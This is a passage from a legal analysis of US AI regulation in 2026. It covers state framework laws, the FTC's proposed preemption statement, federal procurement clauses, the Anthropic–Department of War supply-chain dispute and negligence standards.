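Alder's reference to NIST has a different effect. In its SB 53 framework, Alder writes that it follows the NIST AI RMF, keeps an inventory of all its models and has independent experts test each one for hacking ability before release. This satisfies its duty to describe how it uses outside standards. Alder then releases a model without the independent test. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million by proving that Alder skipped a step it had promised, even if the model turns out to be harmless. Following NIST's advice in every other respect is no defence. Alder could have removed the promise before the release and published its reasons, but doing so afterwards would not undo the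 violation.

Birch therefore gets a possible defence without taking on any new duty under the Texas act, while Alder gets no defence and has to follow what it wrote.

### Do "recognised" standards leave companies guessing?

Companies can reasonably object that these laws don't specify what counts as compliance. The law firm Baker McKenzie raises this problem in *The growing importance of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* and suggests that a company record, for every action in NIST's Playbook (a companion list of suggestions), whether it is relevant, why, and what the company did about it. That is a lot of work, and none of the statutes guarantees that it will be enough. The phrase "another nationally or internationally recognized" framework is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify who must recognise the framework. A trade association could publish a lenient framework, and its members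 could claim it was recognised until a court disagreed.

Legislators can fairly defend such phrases. They usually name NIST or ISO 42001 as well, so a cautious company has an obvious choice. The open wording also lets a company keep a comparable framework it already follows, and spares the legislature from amending the statute whenever a better standard appears. Texas also requires only substantial compliance.

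This reply works better for a defence than for a mandate. A company that wrongly thinks it qualifies for the Texas defence loses some protection, but it is liable only if it also broke one of the act's prohibitions. Under Colorado's original act, a deployer would have broken the law just by choosing an inadequate framework. A mandate should therefore specify which frameworks qualify or give someone the power to decide. New York's S 1169 would let the attorney general designate standards in addition to the NIST AI RMF, much as California's Office of Emergency Services can for incident reporting.

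SB 53 mostly avoids the problem of unclear rules by letting each developer write its own. Those rules can be unclear too, but the developer is then in a poor position to complain. The Midas Project argued that even if OpenAI's rules were unclear, OpenAI could have clarified them before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex.

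## Can a federal agency override state AI laws by issuing a statement?

An agency cannot cancel a state law by announcing that federal law displaces it. The announcement may still persuade a judge, or worry a company that has to obey both state and federal law. In July 2026, on the President's instructions, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed such a statement about AI. Its legal force depends on a ban on "deceptive" business practices that Congress enacted in 1938.

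### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that it is displacing state law. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services, so a court only has to decide whether that wording covers a particular state law.

Conflict preemption doesn't require such a clause. Federal law overrides a state law if nobody could obey both, or if the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. A stricter state law doesn't usually make it impossible to obey both, because a company can meet the stricter standard. The obstacle test is looser, and judges disagree about how freely to use it. In areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as consumer protection, courts presume that Congress did not mean to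 displace state law.

An agency can also preempt state law by regulation, since a valid regulation is federal law too. But the Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency cannot displace state law unless Congress has given it power to act.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let an FDA statement override state law. Diana Levine lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug and sued the manufacturer under Vermont law for an inadequate warning. The FDA had approved the drug's label, and in 2006 it wrote in the introduction to a regulation that its approval preempted such suits. The Court gave this statement no weight, partly because the FDA had earlier said that the regulation would not preempt state law and then changed its position without consulting the states. In general, an agency's view on preemption gets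 only *Skidmore* respect.

### The December 2025 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. The order gives officials a set of tasks but doesn't void any state law.

| Who | Task | Deadline | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
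| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Unclear |
| Commerce Department | Deny listed states some federal broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Unclear |
| FTC | Explain when the ban on deception preempts state laws that alter AI's "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 | Proposed on 1 July, apparently not final |
| FCC | Consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's list | No standard apparently adopted |
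| White House advisers | Recommend a preemption statute | None | Legislative framework published in March |

The advisers may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or states' own use of AI. That limit applies only to the proposed statute, so the Justice Department can still challenge such laws in court.

The funding tasks put pressure on states without preempting their laws. Besides the broadband money, the President told agencies to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. A state that lost money could sue, arguing that Congress never authorized the agency to attach that condition, and the court would interpret the funding statute without deferring to the agency.

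### What the FTC proposed

The FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on the statement, according to the FTC's announcement. The argument in the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) has four steps:

1. AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best output possible.
2. Customers therefore expect the systems to have no hidden aims that work against their own.
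3. A company that steers outputs towards an undisclosed aim deceives its customers, even if it does so to comply with state law.
4. A state law that requires this deception conflicts with the FTC Act, so the federal statute displaces it.

The FTC is concerned with deliberate steering, not mistakes caused by the limits of the technology, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

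The proposal's main example is Colorado's AI law, which Colorado had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) points out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The FTC also objects to the replacement law, under which a developer could be liable when its customers use its product to discriminate. The FTC thinks a developer might distort its model's outputs to reduce that risk.

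### Can a policy statement preempt anything?

A policy statement binds nobody outside the government, so it creates no federal duty for a state law to conflict with. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* describes the FTC's request for comments on its policy statement as a "curious step". The request addresses one of the criticisms in *Wyeth* because it gave states a chance to object, but it doesn't turn the statement into a regulation.

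The FTC's best reply is that the FTC Act itself preempts state law and the statement only explains how. This fits the President's instructions, and courts sometimes find that a statute implicitly preempts state law. But then the statement adds little, because a company sued by Colorado could make the same argument without it.

The FTC could try to make a binding rule instead. Congress lets it define deceptive practices by regulation, using a procedure that includes advance notice and informal hearings. In *American Financial Services Association v. FTC* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a rule that banned lenders from using some debt collection methods that state law allowed. Lenders could obey both governments by not using those methods, but displacing something a state requires would be harder.

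### Is it deceptive to obey a state law?

Suppose a state makes Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, liable if its model unfairly screens out older job applicants. Alder adjusts the model's rankings to prevent this. If it keeps advertising them as pure predictions of job performance, the FTC may have a good case. But if Alder clearly tells employers about the adjustment, it can obey both the state and the FTC. The state law and the FTC's requirements would conflict directly only if the state also forbade Alder to mention the adjustment. Colorado's new law instead requires disclosures.

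Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that deception is a mismatch between what a company tells customers and what it does. The FTC accepts that adequate disclosure changes what customers expect, and he argues that this undermines its claim of a conflict.

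The FTC could still argue that such laws are an obstacle to the FTC Act. Arnold & Porter suggest it might claim that the laws push developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. This version of the theory is more plausible but still weak. If disclosure is hard, the obvious remedy is clearer disclosure, and the FTC already has the power to pursue companies that mislead customers.

The premise about what customers expect is also doubtful. Sayyed argues that slogans the FTC quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner", are too vague to promise anything about how a model was trained. The FTC cites evidence that more than 90 percent of the time, people accept AI answers without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not that they expect a model to have no other aims. The FTC concedes that AI systems probably pursue several aims at once. It exempts cybersecurity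 limits and refusals to produce some kinds of content, though these can frustrate a user just as much as an undisclosed fairness adjustment.

A fairness adjustment also doesn't always make a model less accurate. If Alder's model learned from employers who underrated older workers, correcting for this could make its rankings more accurate.

### How much weight would the FTC's view get?

After Loper Bright, a court would decide for itself what "deceptive" means. That changes little for the statement, which would probably have received only Skidmore respect before 2024 as well. Loper Bright matters more if the FTC makes a formal rule, which could once have received Chevron deference. Now the FTC would have to show either that its reading is the best one or that Congress expressly delegated to it the power to define deceptive practices. The second argument has a fair chance, because the statute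 allows rules that "define with specificity" which practices are deceptive. But even a broad power to define deception wouldn't necessarily let the FTC set aside state discrimination laws. Sayyed thinks the major questions doctrine would give judges another reason to be sceptical.

A court would give the statement little weight under Skidmore, partly because its claim about state law is new. Sayyed notes that the FTC did not try to judge the validity of state laws in its main policy statements on unfairness (1980) and deception (1983). A judge may also notice that the President told the FTC to explain *when* the FTC Act preempts these state laws, which left the agency little room to conclude that it never does.

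Among other critics, the digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. The privacy group EPIC (2026) argues that breaking these laws is more likely to be deceptive than following them. Sayyed's criticism is harder to dismiss as support for AI regulation, because he served at the FTC during President Trump's first term and agrees that hidden steering can deceive people.

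If the FTC adopts the statement, companies will most likely disclose more. A cautious company would keep obeying state law and tell users that it does. Arnold & Porter note that it is unclear whether a general notice that outputs comply with discrimination law would satisfy the FTC.

### The FCC has a better procedure and less authority

The FCC's task could lead to a regulation, which can preempt state law if Congress authorised it. The obvious targets would be disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. But the FCC regulates communications by wire and radio. Its power over AI voices in robocalls comes from a statute about calls, and Congress has passed nothing similar about developers' safety reports. The FCC would now have to persuade a court that publishing a risk assessment for an AI model is a matter for a communications regulator.

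The FCC has lost a similar argument before. When it moved broadband out of a more strictly regulated category in 2017, it also barred states from passing their own net neutrality rules. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the general ban on state rules. The FCC had given up its power to impose such rules when it reclassified broadband, so it could no longer stop states from imposing them.

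### The Justice Department's cases

The task force can ask a judge to block a state law on constitutional grounds, so it doesn't need an agency's reading of a statute. Under the text of the order, laws on Commerce's list are only one possible source of cases, which doesn't support a law firm's claim on Mondaq that Commerce must first refer a law to the task force.

The Justice Department's first target was Colorado. xAI sued over the state's original AI act on 9 April 2026, and the department joined the suit two weeks later. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* says the department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado had agreed not to enforce the act for the time being, and the judge who blocked enforcement in April did not decide whether it was constitutional. NTD's *Judge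 Blocks Enforcement of Colorado’s New AI Law* reports that a department official called the order a "huge win".

The second case concerns a Minnesota law with penalties of up to $500,000 for letting users create fake nude images with AI. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment. In August the department filed a statement that the law went further than federal law, but took no side on whether the court should block it, according to Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026). Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. He noted in an order, quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026), that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. An appeals court then temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*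 (2026).

Neither case depends on the FTC's theory, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

### Is a patchwork of state laws unconstitutional?

The administration complains more broadly that fifty sets of rules make compliance difficult, particularly for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate companies far beyond their borders. Courts read the Constitution as limiting state laws that burden interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no statute.

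However, *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to win with this argument. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork sold there came from other states, and producers complained that California was dictating how farmers elsewhere raised pigs. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge. California treated local and outside producers alike, and the Constitution has no general rule against state laws with large effects elsewhere. A company can still challenge a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits, but differences between state laws are not enough to invalidate one.

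As a policy argument, the complaint is stronger against some laws than others. A small company that sells hiring software in twenty states may need twenty legal opinions, but SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which can afford the legal work.

The states' main reply is that no one else is regulating AI. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress not to suspend state AI laws, partly because it had no federal protections to replace them.

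### Loper Bright also limits deregulation

Under Chevron, the FTC or FCC might have read an old statute broadly to override state AI laws, just as another administration might have done to regulate frontier models. Either action would now have to rest on the best reading of the statute. Critics of the AI statement can cite an argument made by Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman. In 2024 he voted against an FTC rule that banned most noncompete agreements and overrode conflicting state laws, because he thought Congress had not authorised it. A federal judge in Texas set the rule aside that August for lack of authority, and under Ferguson the FTC dropped its appeal in 2025.

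In practice, the limit constrains deregulation less than regulation, because an agency can withdraw guidance or decline to bring cases without defending a new reading of a statute. But federal inaction leaves state laws in force and may encourage states to pass more of them.

Congress could override these laws with a single clause in a statute, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Later attempts had also failed by the spring of 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. No general preemption statute appears to have passed since.

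## How does government buying turn guidance into contract terms?

The federal government can turn its guidance into binding contract terms even without power to regulate the AI industry, because a vendor that wants the sale has to accept those terms.

### From memorandum to invoice

For AI, the process usually starts at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, and has four steps:

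1. OMB issues a memorandum. It binds federal agencies, whose heads answer to the President, but it doesn't bind any company.
2. Each agency changes its purchasing policy. In May 2026, for example, the Department of Energy (2026) turned an OMB memorandum on AI bias into mandatory policy for its contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts.
3. The contracting officer puts a clause into the contract.
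4. The vendor signs. The clause may also oblige it to impose the same terms on its subcontractors, which lawyers call "flowing down".

If the vendor breaches the clause, the agency can demand a correction, withhold payment or terminate the contract for default. In serious cases the government can also debar the vendor from federal contracts in general, usually for up to three years.

The most expensive consequence is a suit under the False Claims Act, which punishes knowingly false claims for government money. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard of the truth but not an honest mistake. An invoice can be false because the company conceals that it broke a "material" term of the contract, even if it delivered the product. A term is material if breaking it could influence the decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make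 a term material just by labelling it so. If an agency regularly pays in full while knowing that vendors break a term, those payments are strong evidence that the term is not material.

### The cybersecurity precedent

The government has already turned cybersecurity guidance into contract terms for defence contractors. In June 2015 NIST published Special Publication 800-171, a list of security requirements for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. Its second revision has 110 requirements, such as multifactor authentication and a written security plan.

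The Defense Department made the list binding within months by naming the publication in a contract clause, which gave contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. The clause referred to whichever version was current when the department invited bids, so a NIST revision could change contractors' duties automatically. When NIST released a third revision in May 2024, the department had to amend the clause to keep contractors on the second revision.

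For years, defense contractors mostly vouched for their own cybersecurity. From late 2020, many had to score themselves, from 110 for full compliance down to −203, and file the score with the Defense Department. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which has appeared in new contracts since 10 November 2025, adds outside checks. Contractors with the least sensitive information assess themselves against 15 basic requirements. Those with more sensitive information must meet 110 requirements, and many will need certification from an independent assessor. The department scheduled wider use of outside certification to begin in November 2026. A senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

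The Justice Department did not wait for CMMC before bringing cases.

| Defendant | Settlement | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | $9 million, July 2022 | Misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity terms |
| Penn State University | $1.25 million, October 2024 | Left required controls out of systems used for 15 contracts |
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | Kept a false score on file |
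| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Used a non-compliant system for work on 29 contracts |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Lacked antivirus software in a laboratory and filed a false score |

MORSECORP's case shows how a published standard helps prove that a contractor lied. The company scored its own security at 104 out of 110 in January 2021. In July 2022, a consultant it had hired said the correct score was −142. The company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Without NIST's numbered list, the two sides could have argued at length about whether the company's security was "adequate".

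In the Raytheon case, the government alleged, among other things, that the company had failed to write a security plan for an internal system. A former director of engineering who had reported this received about $1.5 million of the settlement. The False Claims Act does not require the government to show that hackers stole anything.

These are settlements, so they don't establish how a court would have ruled, and Raytheon did not admit liability. The sums are also small for large contractors such as Raytheon, whose parent company had sales of about $80 billion in 2024. Such a company probably worries more about losing future contracts.

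### What a false claim could cost

A company liable under the False Claims Act must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025 the Justice Department set that penalty at $14,308 to $28,619.

Suppose Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, has a two-year defence contract worth $3 million and sends 24 monthly invoices. The contract requires all 110 security controls. Alder's managers know that several are missing but certify compliance. The government persuades a court that it would have paid $600,000 less for a system with such weak security.

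- Trebled damages: 3 × $600,000 = $1.8 million.
- Penalties: 24 × $14,308 = $343,392 at the lowest rate, or 24 × $28,619 = $686,856 at the highest.
- Total: about $2.14 million to $2.49 million.

The amount Alder owes depends mostly on the estimate of the government's loss. If the court decides that the insecure system was worthless to the government, the trebled damages alone are $9 million. If the government can't prove any loss, Alder still owes the penalties. An engineer who reported the fraud by filing suit would normally receive 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government took over the case. Alder could reduce the damages multiplier from three to as little as two by reporting the violation within 30 days of learning of it and cooperating fully.

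### AI terms so far

Federal AI procurement has reached the stage of memoranda and draft clauses. It doesn't yet have an equivalent of CMMC.

| Instrument | Main demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21 (April 2025) | Agencies must test and monitor their "high-impact" AI | Apparently still in force |
| OMB M-25-22 (April 2025) | Contracts must protect government data and limit dependence on one vendor | Apparently still in force |
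| OMB M-26-04 (December 2025) | Contracts for language models must address truthfulness and neutrality | Expires 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise |
| General Services Administration clause 552.239-7001 | Vendors must safeguard government data in language models | Revised proposal of June 2026, apparently not final |
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defence authorisation act | The Defense Department must create an AI security framework and put it into contracts | Law since 18 December 2025; framework apparently unfinished |

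The White House (2025) announced the first two memoranda together. M-25-21 covers agencies' use of AI. Where an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and provide human oversight. The agency must stop using a system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The requirements affect vendors indirectly, because an agency can't do the tests without their help. M-25-22 covers purchasing and requires, among other things, that contracts bar vendors from using nonpublic government data to train their commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

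M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), implements President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". It requires the language models that agencies buy to follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means they answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build in partisan judgments, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them too.

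Every vendor must supply an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. For more sensitive uses, an agency can ask for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers and the results of bias tests. It can also ask what the developer changed to comply with any other government's rules. This apparently includes state laws, so a developer might have to tell a federal customer how it adjusted its model to comply with Colorado law.

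M-26-04 advises agencies to describe these requirements as "material to eligibility and payment under the contract". OMB says the wording is meant to support termination when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. It would also help the government in a False Claims Act suit, although after *Escobar* it would not be conclusive. A false bias test result would be much easier to prove than a breach of "neutrality", on which reasonable people disagree. Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves, as they did in cybersecurity contracting before CMMC. Agencies need to change existing contracts only where practicable, but should do so before extending them.

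The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services for much of the government, so its standard clause could reach more vendors than any one agency's terms. Under the first draft of the clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contracting officers "must insert the clause" in contracts for AI. The clause would have overridden a vendor's licence terms, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). GSA then extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause, as GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports.

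GSA published a heavily revised version on 17 June. It backed away from demanding a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also added protection for trade secrets and would give vendors written notice and a chance to fix a breach before GSA terminated a contract for cause. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) explains that the duties would still flow down to developers that have no contract with the government. If a small reseller offered Alder's model to an agency, Alder would have to accept the terms or lose the sale. The clause was still a proposal on 20 July, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

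Section 1513 follows the cybersecurity precedent most closely. It requires the Defense Department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), the department must then write the framework into its procurement regulations and the CMMC programme. It must also weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*. If the department produces a numbered list like NIST's, contractors could face the same scores, audits and suits. The NIST AI RMF would be harder to use this way because its users choose which parts to follow.

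### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government can also use contract terms to remove a developer's safeguards. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

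The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree and said he would otherwise exclude it as a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March, he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

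| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
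| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department, 25 September 2026 |

The department argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" over military decisions. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote that the company might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The department later dropped that claim in the California case and argued instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. It said it could no longer trust the company, partly because of Anthropic's criticism in the press. The department's broader concern is understandable, since commanders may not want to depend on a product whose supplier decides which lawful missions it can support.

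Anthropic answered that its limits were only written terms, and that it could not see how the department used Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department and its contractors also tested each new version before using it. Anthropic argued that the statutes were meant for hostile actors who secretly tamper with products, and that the government was punishing it for its public statements. It had offered to help the department switch to another vendor.

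In California, Judge Rita Lin, who is also hearing the Workday case, agreed with Anthropic on nearly everything. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, not open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the department had failed to explain why milder measures would not work and had taken its risk assessment from the wrong official. She ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic the day after the designation that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The department conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings. Lin rejected one claim, that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the department could still choose its vendors.

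A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a divided D.C. Circuit panel upheld the other designation. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive, so it considered only what Anthropic did. It took "manipulate" to mean skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the statute as aimed at deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the department finds unreasonable.

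The two rulings can both stand because the definitions differ. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", and extracting data need not be malicious, so the department had a better textual argument under section 4713. But the other conduct on the list, sabotage and malicious functions, suggests that Congress meant something worse than enforcing a licence. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe the threats it meant to address.

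On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Until the court acts, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain under section 4713, despite Lin's ruling on the other statute.

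### How far purchasing power reaches

A vendor can usually avoid a contract term by not selling to the government, which may cost a frontier developer little if most of its customers are commercial. Exclusion costs far more if it also affects those other customers. Anthropic's federal agreement was worth at most $200 million, but the company told Lin that the government's combined measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, partly because defence contractors would stop buying from it.

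The government later described its section 3252 designation more narrowly. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Defense Department. But Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the D.C. ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, refusing a contract term will be riskier for any company that sells to defence contractors.

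Contract terms also change with the President. In September 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (2024) under President Biden issued M-24-18, a memorandum on buying AI. Its main requirements applied to solicitations from 23 March 2025, and M-25-22 replaced it eleven days later. A clause in a signed contract can outlast the memorandum behind it, because it stays in force until the contract ends or someone changes it. But many contracts contain options that the government must renew each year, which gives a new administration regular chances to ask for different terms.

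Presidents who want the same term in every contract often rely on the Procurement Act of 1949, which lets them set policies they consider necessary for an economical and efficient purchasing system. Courts disagree about how far this power extends. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let President Carter require large contractors to follow national wage and price standards that were voluntary for everyone else. The court accepted that lower inflation would reduce the government's costs.

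Later Presidents had less success. In 2021 President Biden required contractors to follow a task force's COVID-19 guidance, which told them to have their workers vaccinated. Three federal appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement, largely because they thought the Act concerned purchasing rather than public health. A fourth sided with Biden but vacated its decision after he withdrew the requirement. Appeals courts also split over Biden's minimum wage for contractors' workers. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits upheld it, while the Ninth ruled against it in November 2024.

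Terms about the product are the safest under these cases. Requiring the model an agency buys to be accurate and secure is obviously connected to efficient purchasing. M-26-04 mostly stays within that limit, since it concerns the outputs of models the government buys. A clause that required Alder to have outsiders test all its models for dangerous capabilities, including those it never sold to the government, would look more like the vaccine mandate. Section 1513 avoids much of this problem because Congress specifically ordered the Defense Department to put AI security terms into contracts.

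### Contract terms after Loper Bright

Loper Bright affects a contract clause less than a rule because the vendor agreed to the clause. If Alder promises an agency an independent security test and doesn't carry it out, the agency doesn't have to show that an old statute covers language models. The court only has to decide what the contract requires and whether Alder did it. Unclear wording in a contract also helps an agency less than unclear wording in a statute did under Chevron. When a contract has two reasonable meanings, courts often prefer the one that favours the party that did not write it, which is usually the vendor because the government writes most of its own clauses. But a vendor that notices an obvious ambiguity is expected to ask about it before bidding.

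Few vendors truly negotiate a standard clause, however, and the government still needs legal authority to impose one. Although the APA exempts contracts from notice and comment, a procurement statute generally requires agencies to publish purchasing rules for public comment if they would significantly affect contractors. If an agency skips that step or exceeds its authority, a vendor can challenge the clause before signing, and the court will interpret the procurement statutes for itself. In a December 2025 case from another field, the Federal Circuit, which hears many government contract appeals, refused to defer to an agency's reading of a statute merely because the agency had a general power to make rules, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Lesko v. United States* (2025).

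Who interprets a statute also matters when an agency excludes a vendor. In the Anthropic cases, both courts analysed the definition of "supply chain risk" themselves, as Loper Bright requires for questions of law. The D.C. Circuit then deferred to the department's national security judgment about the risk Anthropic posed. The more broadly a court reads the definition, the more of the exclusion decision it reviews with that deference. At the oral argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judges who regard a model's behaviour as hard to predict may be reluctant to second-guess officials who say the model is dangerous.

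## Do courts treat AI frameworks as the standard of reasonable care?

A person injured by an AI system can cite the NIST AI RMF against a developer that never promised to follow it and never sold anything to the government. Courts have accepted voluntary guidelines as evidence for decades, in cases about playgrounds and cruise ships, but no court appears to have accepted the NIST framework as evidence yet.

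### Where a framework enters a negligence case

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty to take care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and so caused the plaintiff harm. A judge normally decides whether there was a duty, and a jury decides the rest.

A framework mainly helps prove breach. If Alder, the developer from the earlier examples, releases a model without testing it, an expert witness can tell the jury that NIST recommends testing before release. A framework can also help show that Alder should have foreseen the harm. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) describes *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), an English case in which a man ignored his neighbours' repeated warnings that his hayrick might catch fire. It did, the fire damaged nearby buildings, and the court held him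 liable. NIST's published lists of AI risks could count as a similar warning.

Ignoring the NIST AI RMF is not negligence per se, because no general law requires developers to follow it. Under negligence per se, breaking a law takes the place of evidence about what a reasonable person would do. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court treated driving a buggy at night without the lights that a statute required as negligence in itself. The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of tort law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It doesn't bind courts, but many follow it. It limits negligence per se to unexcused breaches of a statute designed to prevent the kind of accident that happened and to protect people like the plaintiff. Even if a state made an AI framework compulsory, the plaintiff would have to show that the legislature meant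 to prevent this kind of accident.

Injured people often add other claims to negligence, and a framework has a different effect on each.

| Claim | What the plaintiff must show | If the company followed a framework | If the company ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company took less care than a reasonable one | Some evidence of care | Some evidence of carelessness |
| Negligence per se | The company broke a law meant to prevent this kind of accident | No defence | No effect, unless a law requires the framework |
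| Design defect | In many states, that a reasonable safer design was available | Some evidence of a sound design, but inadmissible in a few states | May help show that a safer design was possible |
| Failure to warn | The product lacked a reasonable warning | Some evidence that the warning was adequate | May help show that the company should have known of the risk |
| Punitive damages | Usually, that the company knowingly disregarded a danger | Helps, unless the company knew of a remaining danger | Not enough alone |

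### Industry custom and advisory guidelines

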